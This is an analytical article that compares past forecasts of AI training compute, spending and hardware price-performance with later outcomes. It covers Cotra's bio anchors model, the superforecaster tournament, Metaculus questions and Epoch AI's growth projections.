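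In one question, participants forecast the compute cost of the largest single AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, giving five percentiles for each date, from the 5th to the 95th. Either 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the three questions that correspond to parts of Cotra's model. Their median forecast of the compute cost by the end of 2024 was $35 million, with a 90 percent range of $10 million to $70 million. The ends of that range are the group's median 5th and 95th percentiles, so at least half of the superforecasters saw no more than a 5 percent chance of a run costing over $70 million.

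The experts' median was $60 million, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Between 14 and 21 experts answered these questions, and only five or six of them specialized in AI. The experts started well above the superforecasters and closer to the outcome, but lowered their figures after discussion, which made their forecast on this question less accurate. The superforecasters raised their figures slightly.

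Hadshar calculates that the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply a doubling time of 8.4 years, which would raise the cost from $35 million in 2024 to about $300 million in 2050. Grok 4 passed that level in 2025, at an estimated $490 million. The typical superforecaster's 95th percentile implies about $1 billion in 2050, which is close to what Cotra expected for 2025.

### Why the superforecasters expected so little

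Many participants estimated what the largest training runs cost in 2022 and multiplied that by a modest factor. Those with higher forecasts tended to follow Cotra, expecting spending to rise quickly toward the limits set by company budgets and past megaprojects.

One team wrote that training costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years", since DeepMind's AlphaZero and Google's PaLM had cost similar amounts. Here too, starting the comparison with DeepMind's unusually expensive Go programs makes the following years look flat. The cost of training language models was rising. Another team put GPT-3's training cost at $4.6 million in 2020, less than half of what the first team thought runs cost in 2022.

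The second team also used the failure of OpenAI's trend as evidence. It repeated Lyzhov's estimate of what staying on the trend would have cost in 2021 and Carey's argument about company budgets. Both points were correct, but they ruled out only growth as fast as OpenAI's trend. They were consistent with the two- or threefold annual rise in costs that followed.

The superforecasters' multiplier was reasonable for the short term. Going from $10 million in October 2022 to $35 million at the end of 2024 requires growth of about 78 percent a year, which is within the 34 to 91 percent range that Epoch AI later used for growth in spending and that Hadshar cites. Most of the error for 2024 came from the $10 million base. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 at an amortized cost of about $40 million, so the largest run had probably passed the superforecasters' 2024 median two months before the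 tournament closed. Applying the same multiplier to $40 million would have given $140 million. After 2024, the main problem was the growth rate, because the superforecasters' range for 2024 to 2050 implied only 6.4 to 11 percent a year.

Some teams expected a shortage of training text to hold spending down. DeepMind had shown in 2022, with its Chinchilla model, that developers were making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. One team inferred that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. GPT-4 took about eight times the compute of PaLM, which was itself larger than Chinchilla. Participants also cited cost-cutting at Meta and Google, the practical difficulty of runs lasting more than a few months, and the possibility that companies had been spending for prestige.

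Developers used the savings from cheaper chips and better algorithms to train larger models, and they also spent more. Several teams had thought the savings would offset the growth of models, as would happen if developers were aiming for a fixed level of performance.

### Scoring the two forecasts

The tournament's question included unreleased models, and a panel of experts would decide the answer if no authoritative source existed. In September 2025, the institute released *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Of the tournament's 172 questions, the report scores forecasts on 38 that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's summary of the report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, lists "other AI progress indicators" among the subjects covered but gives no result for the spending question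 or the hardware-price question. Scoring those forecasts therefore requires outside estimates.

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, or about $2 an hour. At that price, Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $60 million, and Grok 3, with about 200 million GPU-hours, about $400 million. xAI announced Grok 3 in February 2025, but according to *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post about compute trends, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 were pretrained in 2024 on about 100,000 H100s. Grok 3 therefore probably falls within the tournament's deadline, although some of its GPU-hours may have been used in early 2025.

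The table shows how both forecasts did on each measure of cost. The third row is the cost of the run multiplied by 2.2, Cottier and colleagues' median for the compute used in developing a model, as a multiple of the run's compute. The last row is the cost of 100,000 H100s at $15,000 each. This is a minimum, because $15,000 was the 2020 price of the older A100.

| Measure | Outcome by end of 2024 | Error factor, superforecasters ($35 million) | Outcome in 2025 | Error factor, Cotra ($1 billion) |
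|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run, released models only | $60 million (Llama 3.1 405B) | 1.7 | $490 million (Grok 4) | 0.5 |
| One run, including unreleased models | $400 million (Grok 3) | 11 | at least $490 million | at least 0.5 |
| One run plus experiments | $880 million | 25 | $1.1 billion | 1.1 |
| Purchase price of the chips | at least $1.5 billion | at least 43 | at least $1.5 billion | at least 1.5 |

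The second row is the fairest comparison because Cotra's forecast covered only the final run, not experiments or salaries, and both forecasts included unreleased models. By that comparison, Cotra's figure was about twice too high and the superforecasters' was about 11 times too low. With costs growing 2.4-fold a year, Cotra's forecast was about ten months ahead of actual costs and the superforecasters' was almost three years behind. If Cotra's forecast was for the start of 2025, the best comparison is Grok 3, and the forecast was 2.5 times too high.

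Someone who looked only at released models in December 2024 would have found the superforecasters too low by a factor of 1.7, a respectable result, and would have thought a billion-dollar run remote. Broader measures of cost, by contrast, bring Cotra's forecast close to the outcome and make the superforecasters' error much larger.

The cost estimates are uncertain. If Cottier and colleagues' margin of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate applies here, Grok 4 cost between about $150 million and $2 billion, a range that includes Cotra's figure, and Grok 3 cost between $120 million and $1.6 billion. Even the low end for Grok 3 is above the superforecasters' 95th percentile of $70 million.

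Cotra's forecasts for earlier dates were less accurate. GPT-3 cost about a quarter of the $20 million forecast for the end of 2020, and in 2022 the tournament's teams still thought the largest known runs cost about $10 million. GPT-4 came eight months after Cotra's deadline for an $80 million run and still cost less than that, whether measured by its amortized cost or its leaked rental cost of $63 million. Judging by known runs, the forecasts were at least four times too high, though companies might have completed more expensive runs in secret, as Cotra expected.

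Cotra's figure for 2025 came closer partly because two errors offset each other. Cotra assumed that the cost of the largest run would double every six months, but it doubled about every nine months between GPT-3, at $4.6 million, and Grok 4, at $490 million. Cotra also started from the AlphaStar run, which cost only about $1 million, so the assumed growth began from too low a base.

### What the superforecasters could have known

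The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Hadshar points out that no one outside OpenAI could then be sure how much it was spending on GPT-4, and that Epoch AI's estimate dates from 2023. Forecasters also had less historical data to work from. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems*, which found that spending on compute had grown much faster than Moore's law over the previous decade, was published after the tournament.

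Critics replied that Microsoft had publicly invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, about half of it as computing, and that GPT-3's later success had given companies a reason to build larger models. The superforecasters' 95th-percentile forecast for the largest run implied a cost of about $140 million in the early 2030s, little more than a quarter of the value of the computing Microsoft had promised OpenAI in 2019.

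An investment spread over several years and many projects allows only a rough estimate of the cost of one run. Dividing $500 million of computing by Cotra's ratio of 2 to 10 between the cost of a whole project and that of its final run gives $50 million to $250 million, all above the superforecasters' $35 million. Five months before the tournament began, Lohn and Musser had also published an estimate of about $200 million for a hypothetical GPT-4. The superforecasters could not have known GPT-4's cost, but they had public evidence for a higher median and, above all, a much wider range.

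The late arrival of ChatGPT is a weaker defense of their longer-term forecasts. They expected spending to grow by only about 9 percent a year for 25 years, although the cost of the largest language-model runs had already been rising much faster. Uncertainty about one secret model might excuse a starting figure for 2022 that was too low, but it does not explain such slow growth afterward.

Simple extrapolation would have done better. Growth of 2.4-fold a year from GPT-3's $4.6 million gives about $250 million at the end of 2024. Participants could not have looked up that rate, which comes from a study published in 2024, but the comparison fits the tournament's wider results. On the 38 resolved questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was considerably more accurate,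 but the institute found no evidence that even the median beat the algorithm.

### Computing power per dollar

Participants in the tournament also forecast the lowest price that one GFLOPS (a billion operations per second) would reach on a widely used processor by the end of 2024. Converted to Cotra's units, the superforecasters' median was 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, with a 90 percent range of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸.

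Cotra's original forecast for 2025 was 4 × 10¹⁷. It started from 10¹⁷ in 2020 and assumed a doubling every two and a half years. In 2022, Cotra raised the whole forecast almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ for 2025, after finding three problems with the starting value:

- It used Nvidia's V100, which the A100 replaced in late 2020 with two to three times the performance per dollar.
- It used public rental prices, but large companies paid two to three times less.
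- It assumed that chips achieved a third of their peak speed, and developers had since reached about half.

Taking 2.5 for each of the first two corrections and 1.5 for the third gives 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4.

By 2023, Epoch AI put the best chips at 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, six times the superforecasters' median for the end of 2024 and well outside their range. Part of the difference arose because the question specified the retail price on release, which excluded the discounts that Cotra included. But many participants had also relied on an outdated Wikipedia article linked in the question. Hadshar quotes one team as reporting that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and that most forecasters were predicting worse prices than those already achieved.

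Cotra's forecast allowed for incomplete utilization, so an actual training run tests it better than Epoch AI's figure for the best chip. A run gets less from each dollar than the chip offers on paper, because chips don't run at full speed and developers also pay for networking and electricity. Dividing Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's compute by its estimate of the cost gives 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which makes the original forecast 2.5 times too low and the revised one almost four times too high. Google may have come closer to the revision, since Gemini 1.0 Ultra achieved about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar of amortized cost in 2023. Against the chip figure, the revision looks very accurate and the original looks ten times too low.

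Cotra did better on how fast performance per dollar would improve. Cottier and colleagues' assumption about how quickly newer chips make older ones lose value corresponds to a doubling every 2.2 years. Cotra had assumed a doubling every 2.5 years, and the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply one every 4.1 years.

Multiplying Cotra's original forecasts for spending and hardware gives the size of the largest run in 2025:

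$1 billion × 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's forecast of spending was twice too high and her forecast of compute per dollar was 2.5 times too low, so the errors almost canceled. The resulting forecast of training compute was one of the most accurate long-range forecasts from the period, partly by luck. With the revised hardware figure, the same calculation gives 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 7.6 times too high, or about 15 months too early. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the end of 2024, barely more than GPT-4 used in 2022 and about a nineteenth of Grok 3's compute.

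### Where Cotra's model went wrong

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, found in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that Cotra had been "pretty close" on spending and on compute per dollar, and had more or less predicted the boom in data-center construction. The large error was in algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. Cotra expected an improvement of about 30 percent a year, while Alexander uses 200 percent, a threefold gain, as the actual figure.

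Alexander's numbers come from John Crox's 2025 review of a model that Tom Davidson had built on Cotra's. Crox used Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025 and projections of companies' plans, so the comparison is partly with newer forecasts. It also concerns yearly growth rates, whereas the error factors for the $1 billion run concern its level. In Crox's figures, compute grows 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, making training about 10.7 times more effective each year. Cotra and Davidson had expected a 3.6-fold yearly gain from both combined. Over five years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 230. Algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of about 65. The remaining factor of three to four comes from faster growth in compute, partly because Cotra's model did not include the lengthening of training runs.

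The algorithmic forecast relied mainly on a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy at recognizing images halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra assumed that progress toward TAI would be slower, because researchers can optimize directly for a narrow test but not for such a vague goal, and lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years. According to Alexander, later research showed that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, because more improvements remain to be found. Image recognition at AlexNet's level was an easy task by then, so Cotra should have shortened the halving time instead. Cotra had warned that this part of the model had received the least thought.

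The superforecasters came closer here, though they were answering a narrower question. Their forecasts for image recognition imply a halving time of 1.6 years, or an improvement of 54 percent a year, still far below Alexander's 200 percent.

Cotra's median date for TAI was 2050, and Davidson's version of the model gave 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the date moved to 2030. Replacing Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' moves her date to about 2090, and Hadshar found that their slow growth in spending was the largest single reason. The superforecasters' figures for both spending and hardware were less accurate than Cotra's.

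## Metaculus forecasts of the largest training run in 2023 and 2025

In October 2022, while the superforecasters were finishing their spending forecasts, the online forecasting platform Metaculus asked its users how many FLOP the largest AI training run would take. The users' answers are easier to check than the spending forecasts because checking them requires no assumptions about prices.

The question about the largest training run was one of 30 in *Forecasting Our World in Data*, a Metaculus tournament on measures of human progress that the research publication Our World in Data tracks, such as life expectancy and the number of nuclear warheads. Participants made forecasts for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122, and Metaculus reported them in February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release.

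Both the public and a group of professional forecasters answered the compute question. The public tournament was open to everyone on Metaculus and drew an average of 19 forecasters per question. Metaculus also recruited about 20 professionals, at least 10 of whom answered each question put to them. They had to score in the top 2 percent of Metaculus users and have forecast on at least 75 questions that had since resolved. Metaculus reported the median of the professionals' forecasts and, for the public, a combined forecast that gives more weight to people with better records.

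The table compares both groups' forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates for the largest known run at the end of each year. The last column is based on an assumed fivefold growth in compute each year.

| Forecast | Forecast compute (FLOP) | Outcome (FLOP) | Error factor | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, 2023 | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 7.7 | 1.3 |
| Public, 2023 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | 3.8 | 0.8 |
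| Professionals, 2025 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 17 | 1.8 |
| Public, 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 7.6 | 1.3 |

GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained before the tournament opened, already exceeded both the professionals' and the public's forecasts for 2023. Gemini 1.0 Ultra passed the professionals' 2025 forecast two years early. Even if Grok 4 took only a third of the compute that Epoch AI estimates, the professionals' 2025 forecast was too low by a factor of almost six and the public's by a factor of 2.5.

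### Growth of twofold a year

The professionals' forecasts rise 4.5-fold from 2023 to 2025, or 2.1-fold a year, and the public's rise slightly faster, at 2.3-fold a year. Both rates are close to a doubling every 10 months or so, which the forecasters expected "for at least the next few years", according to Metaculus. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts growth in the training compute of the most notable models at 4.1-fold a year since 2010.

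The forecasters' error came almost entirely from the growth rate, because they had a good starting point. They took Minerva as the record, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on mathematics, and Google had disclosed that training PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Sevilla and colleagues had published a better rate earlier that year, their 5.7-month doubling time for all notable systems, alongside the 9.9 months for the largest. Starting from PaLM in April 2022, the two rates give very different results:

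| Doubling time | End of 2023 (FLOP) | End of 2025 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7 months | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 9.9 months | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |

The faster rate gives a figure within 6 percent of Grok 4's training compute, and the slower one gives figures close to the public's forecasts. Forecasters may well have taken their ten-month doubling from the slower trend. That was sensible because the question concerned the largest runs, although the early Go programs had made that trend less steep. Nobody could have been sure in 2022 which rate would hold, but taking the geometric mean of the two results for 2025 would have given 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only three times too low. Secrecy about GPT-4 is a weak excuse for the low forecasts, because published data pointed to much higher figures.

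The forecasts also implied slow growth in spending. One professional quoted by Metaculus estimated that processors' performance per dollar grew 1.35-fold a year from 2006 to 2021. At that rate, for compute to grow 2.1-fold a year, spending would have to grow only about 1.6-fold a year, even if all the growth came from better hardware and higher spending. That is well below the 2.4-fold annual growth in spending that Cottier and colleagues later found.

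For 2023, the professionals thought it likely "but not guaranteed" that someone would release a model larger than Minerva, although they expected GPT-4 by the end of that year. Their median forecast was only 2.6 times PaLM's compute. They discussed the capital and energy costs of larger runs and, for later years, the chance that developers would run out of data. Several expected growth in training compute to slow eventually to the rate of improvement in chip performance per dollar, possibly starting as early as 2025.

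### Why the public came closer

The public's compute forecasts were about twice as high as the professionals' for both years. This is little evidence that the public had better judgment, because the forecasts for the two years are not independent. A group whose forecast for 2023 is too low will probably also be too low for 2025.

Other questions in the tournament suggest that the public simply expected faster growth in computing. For the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer in 2025, the professionals forecast 4.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and the public 4.5 × 10¹⁸. The record in November 2025 was 1.8 × 10¹⁸, so the public's forecast was further off. The professional who estimated hardware progress had assumed that the record would keep growing 1.53-fold a year, its average since 2011, but growth slowed. Extending the growth of AI training compute since 2010 in the same way would have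 predicted training compute much better than the professionals' median did.

An earlier tournament on AI progress ran on Metaculus and in parallel on the prediction platform Hypermind. Its forecasters also overestimated growth in compute, and they underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. But according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, a copy of the analysis with readers' discussion, "compute" there referred to the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest had no GPUs. The result is therefore consistent with the later miss on supercomputers and does not conflict with the underestimates of training compute.

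### Investment in AI companies

The tournament also included the Metaculus question *What will be total annual investment (in 2021 USD) in AI companies* (2022). The professionals predicted $195 billion for 2023 and $340 billion for 2025, while the public predicted $282 billion and $489 billion. According to Metaculus, forecasters disagreed about the near term because of the weak economy, and they worried that the meaning of "AI company" would shift as more businesses adopted AI.

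The professionals' forecast for 2023 was closer. In October 2025, a panel beside another question on the site, Aldred and elifland's *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment in AI* (2023), showed $168.2 billion for 2023, apparently the final result. The professionals' forecast was 16 percent higher than this, and the public's was 68 percent higher. Investment had fallen slightly in real terms since 2021, when it was $176.5 billion according to Good Judgment Open's *Will total global corporate investment in AI in 2023 reach or exceed* (2023).

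That question, on the rival platform Good Judgment Open, was whether corporate AI investment would reach $300 billion in 2023. The crowd's final forecast was a 24 percent chance, and investment fell short. The threshold was about $267 billion in 2021 dollars, less than the Metaculus public's central forecast. Metaculus users therefore thought investment would probably reach a level that Good Judgment Open's users thought unlikely, though Good Judgment Open's users could update their forecasts until the end of the year.

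How the 2025 forecast compares with the outcome depends on what counts as investment. Our World in Data's *Corporate investment in artificial intelligence by type* uses figures from Stanford University's AI Index that cover mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, private investment and public offerings. These total $581.7 billion for 2025, including $344.7 billion of private investment. Prices had risen about 19 percent since 2021, so the table converts both figures to 2021 dollars.

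| What counts as investment | Outcome in 2025 (2021 dollars) | Error factor, professionals ($340 billion) | Error factor, public ($489 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All corporate deals | about $490 billion | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Private investment only | about $290 billion | 0.85 | 0.6 |

The public's forecast was almost exactly right under the broader definition, which is closer to the question's wording. Both groups were too high under the narrower definition, though the professionals were closer. By October 2025, Metaculus users had raised their forecast for that year to $634 billion, about 30 percent above the outcome under the broader definition.

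Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025) is a narrower series based on CSET's data, with a warning that it probably understates the total. None of these measures includes hyperscalers' spending on their own data centers, since Our World in Data's corporate series excludes publicly traded companies and firms' internal spending. The investment question therefore measured deals involving AI companies, and forecasters could predict those well while greatly underestimating training compute.

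### Other platform questions

Metaculus users had earlier expected larger training runs than occurred. In 2019, they gave a 70 percent chance that a training run would reach about 6 × 10²³ FLOP by the end of the year (*Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations*, 2019). No run did, and GPT-3 used only half that much compute in 2020. OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling trend, extended from AlphaGo Zero, would have reached that level in the spring of 2018, so even forecasters who gave a 70 percent chance had some doubt about the trend.

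Two years later, the crowd's forecast was close. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) covered the record at several dates. For one of them, the median forecast was 16,980 petaflop/s-days, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the crowd put a 50% probability on the range from 7,718 to 37,330. According to Metaculus, the result was 13,500, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The median was 1.3 times too high, equivalent to less than two months of growth in frontier training compute.

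Between 2019 and 2022, the crowd's forecasts went from too high to about right to much too low. The first and last errors plausibly both came from relying on the trends known at the time. In 2019, the best-known trend was OpenAI's. By late 2022, forecasters had seen that it no longer held, and they had a slower trend for the largest systems to replace it.

Forecasts of cost improved after GPT-4 came out. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) opened in June 2023 and had only 25 forecasters. For the part that has resolved, the median forecast was $128 million, with the middle half of the distribution between $60 million and $214 million. Metaculus gives the result as $178 million, so the median was 1.4 times too low, or about five months behind at the usual growth in costs. The median was also nearly four times the superforecasters' $35 million for the end of 2024.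 But the result is more than four times Cottier and colleagues' estimate of $40 million for GPT-4's amortized cost, and the median would have been three times too high against that estimate.

Questions about parameter counts are a poor substitute for questions about compute. Metaculus forecasters gave a 90 percent chance of Yes on *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* (Barnett 2020), which resolved Yes in March 2022. Lohn and Musser estimated that fully training a model of that size would have taken more than a hundred times the compute of the largest known runs. But a mixture-of-experts model, or any model trained only briefly, can have a very high parameter count and use much less compute. Metaculus later asked separately about dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and forecasters gave those a 15 percent chance.

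On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, *How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* let traders bet on a set of ranges. In mid-2025, they gave a 60 percent chance that the model would use more than 4.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, including 29 percent for more than 1.4 × 10²⁷. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August. A year later, the largest training run that outside researchers had found was still Grok 4's, which used less compute than some of these traders had expected for GPT-5.

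### When the data change

Under the standard rule of the Our World in Data tournament, the earliest credible figure from Our World in Data determines a question's outcome, regardless of later revisions. If that figure contains a "significant error", Metaculus may change the result at its discretion. If Our World in Data stops publishing the figure, Metaculus may use another source or declare the question ambiguous.

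This rule works well for figures such as economic growth, which statisticians usually revise by small amounts, but estimates of training compute can change by much more. The 13,500 petaflop/s-days in the 2021 question probably refers to Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Microsoft and Nvidia announced in October 2021. Epoch AI now lists that model at 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 9,950 petaflop/s-days. If the question had resolved at that figure, the crowd's median would have been 1.7 times too high instead of 1.3 times. Metaculus resolved another part of the same question at 321,000 petaflop/s-days, or 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches neither Epoch AI's current estimate for GPT-4 nor its estimate for Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

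The errors also depend on when the data was compiled. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023, and outsiders needed time to estimate its compute. If the first usable data for 2023 had left it out, GPT-4 would have been the largest recorded run. The professionals' error factor would then be 3.2 instead of 7.7, and the public's would be 1.6 instead of 3.8.

The data can also arrive late. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* takes its figures from Epoch AI but does not update them when Epoch does. In September 2025, Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) still used data from 12 March, four months before xAI announced Grok 4. Metaculus can be slow to resolve questions too. The 2023 part of a question on economic growth in the same tournament, Beck's *What will world real GDP growth per capita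 be* (2022), closed on 1 January 2024 and resolved more than 13 months later. By the time Metaculus consults the "earliest" figure, the underlying estimates may have changed several times.

A platform that ignores revisions can award prizes and scores without reopening old questions, but its forecasters are then partly predicting what a database will contain on a particular day. The latest estimates are a better standard for judging how well people foresaw the growth of AI, even where they differ from a platform's official result.

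Other platforms use different rules. The Manifold market uses OpenAI's own figure if there is one, and otherwise Epoch AI's first credible estimate. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, about a run of 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027, also puts developers' statements ahead of Epoch AI's estimates. Using developers' figures avoids some of the uncertainty in outside estimates, but developers have a commercial interest in how large their models appear.

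A forecasting question can also lose the source needed to resolve it. In Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), forecasters gave a 90 percent chance that the government would find that a run had reached 10²⁶ FLOP before 2026. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the executive order that had required developers to report such runs. Four weeks later, xAI announced Grok 3, which had been trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

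## Epoch AI's projection of four- to five-fold growth a year

In late 2022, Metaculus forecasters expected the compute used in the largest training run to grow about twofold a year. In May 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training compute had been growing four- to fivefold a year. It recommended that range as a baseline for forecasts, before any adjustment for bottlenecks or speed-ups, and thought the trend would probably hold in the near term. Over three years, annual doubling gives eightfold growth, while Epoch AI's rates give 64- to 125-fold growth.

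### The data and the fits

Epoch AI had three times as many compute estimates as in 2022, and it fitted trends to two overlapping groups, notable models and frontier models. A model was notable if its paper had more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a well-known benchmark, it was historically important or many people used it. A frontier model was one of the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

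The top-ten definition was new. Two years earlier, the researchers had selected systems far above the general trend and found that their training compute doubled every 9.9 months, or grew 2.3-fold a year. Epoch AI acknowledged that the new definition gives noticeably faster growth, so part of the gap between its rate and the Metaculus forecasts may come from how it chose the models.

On a graph of the logarithm of compute against time, a constant growth rate is a straight line. Epoch AI compared the fit of straight lines, lines that bend once, lines that jump once and curves that keep getting steeper, using 1,000 random resamples of the data. For notable models, no alternative reliably fit better than the straight line. For the top ten models, a line that bends around 2018 fit better in every resample, which means growth at the frontier had slowed.

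The table lists the main results. The last column starts from the training compute of Gemini 1.0 Ultra (5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, December 2023) and applies each growth rate for 19 months, to July 2025, when xAI announced Grok 4.

| Models | Period | Growth a year (90% interval) | Projection for July 2025 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 (3.7 to 4.6) | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Top ten | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 (4.9 to 5.7) | 7.0 × 10²⁶ |
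| Top ten, without two AlphaGo systems | after 2018 | 4.2 (3.6 to 4.9) | 4.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Top ten, with them | after 2018 | 3.3 (2.8 to 4.1) | 3.3 × 10²⁶ |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 (7.4 to 12.2) | 1.8 × 10²⁷ |
| Top ten language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 (3.1 to 7.3) | 6.4 × 10²⁶ |

AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero distort this trend as they distorted OpenAI's, so Epoch AI left them out of its preferred fit. If the trend line is allowed to jump instead of only changing slope, the recent growth rate is 4.8-fold a year without the AlphaGo systems and 4.4-fold with them. "Four to five" is therefore a judgment based on several defensible fits, which give rates from 3.3- to 5.3-fold a year for frontier models. Epoch AI said it was not confident in its interpretation.

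Training compute for language models grew much faster because they started small and caught up with the rest of the field around 2020. OpenAI's models show the effect of a low starting point. *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)* (Parekh, 2026), citing New York Times figures, reports that their training compute rose fifty-million-fold, or about ninefold a year, in the eight years after GPT-1, a period that includes the catch-up.

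Epoch AI also estimated growth separately for the largest models of three companies. Their training compute had grown fivefold a year at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and sevenfold at Meta, though the interval for OpenAI ran from threefold to tenfold.

### The backward check and the forward test

To show that the rate held, Epoch AI projected training compute from GPT-3 in May 2020 to the release dates of the two largest models of the time, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Growth of four- to five-fold a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁵ for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train them, 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, fall within those ranges.

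Epoch AI estimated the growth rates from data that included Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Grok 4, so comparing the rates with those models does not test a forecast, and a large miss was unlikely. Epoch AI also asked what someone with only the data from before GPT-3 would have concluded. In that data, training compute had grown 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models, so a forecast of anything from three- to sevenfold annual growth would have been defensible. Those two rates give 1.5 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP by Gemini 1.0 Ultra's release, and the estimates differ by a factor of 76 by Grok 4's. Both models fall within the range, but it was too wide to be useful for planning a data center.

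Models released after Epoch AI published its projection are the real test of it. Starting from Gemini 1.0 Ultra's training compute, four- to five-fold growth a year gives 4.5 to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released that month, used about 5 × 10²⁶, which is within that range. For Grok 3, released in February 2025, the projection gives 2.5 to 3.3 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ is above that range, while R&D World's count of GPU-hours implies 2 to 3.6 × 10²⁶.

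That is an excellent result, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers only 19 months. Epoch AI also grades its figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra as low-precision. If the compute ratio between the two models were off by up to a factor of three in either direction, growth could have been anywhere from 2.1- to 8.6-fold a year. The test is evidence against the 9.5-fold trend for all language models, but it provides little evidence on whether 3.3- or 5.3-fold was the better rate for frontier models.

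Measuring over a longer period gives a more precise growth rate. Grok 4 came out a little over five years after GPT-3 and used about 1,600 times as much training compute, which is 4.2-fold growth a year. OpenAI disclosed the figure for GPT-3, but the one for Grok 4 is an estimate. A threefold error in that estimate would change the annual growth rate only to 3.4-fold or 5.2-fold.

### Late 2026

Epoch AI's projection, extended to December 2026, gives 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP at fourfold annual growth and 6.3 × 10²⁷ at fivefold. The largest training run with a published compute figure is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Parekh reports took nearly an octillion calculations, or just under 10²⁷ FLOP. If no larger run exists, the projection was three to six times too high by the end of 2026, and the largest run was 10 to 14 months behind it.

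In November 2026, Epoch AI still gave fivefold growth a year since 2020 as the current trend. But it put the total rise at about 10,000-fold, which growth at that rate from the start of 2020 would have reached by autumn 2025. The fivefold rate therefore describes the years up to 2025 better than it describes 2026.

The four- to fivefold rule put a pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP between October 2025 and February 2026. In an interview for Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, published after GPT-5 came out, Epoch AI data analyst Josh You estimated that no new run of that size would appear until 2027. He based that estimate on counting chips rather than extrapolating the growth trend, and it was much closer, though perhaps slightly too late.

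Josh You estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. Such a run would have occupied around half the company's GPUs for three months, when it also needed them to serve users and run experiments. He called that "pretty irresponsible". OpenAI had made each numbered GPT model about 100 times larger than the one before. A 100-fold increase every two years would require computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which he thought unrealistic. The same increase every three years would require nearly fivefold annual growth, which he called ambitious but perhaps feasible.

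### The largest runs and the best models

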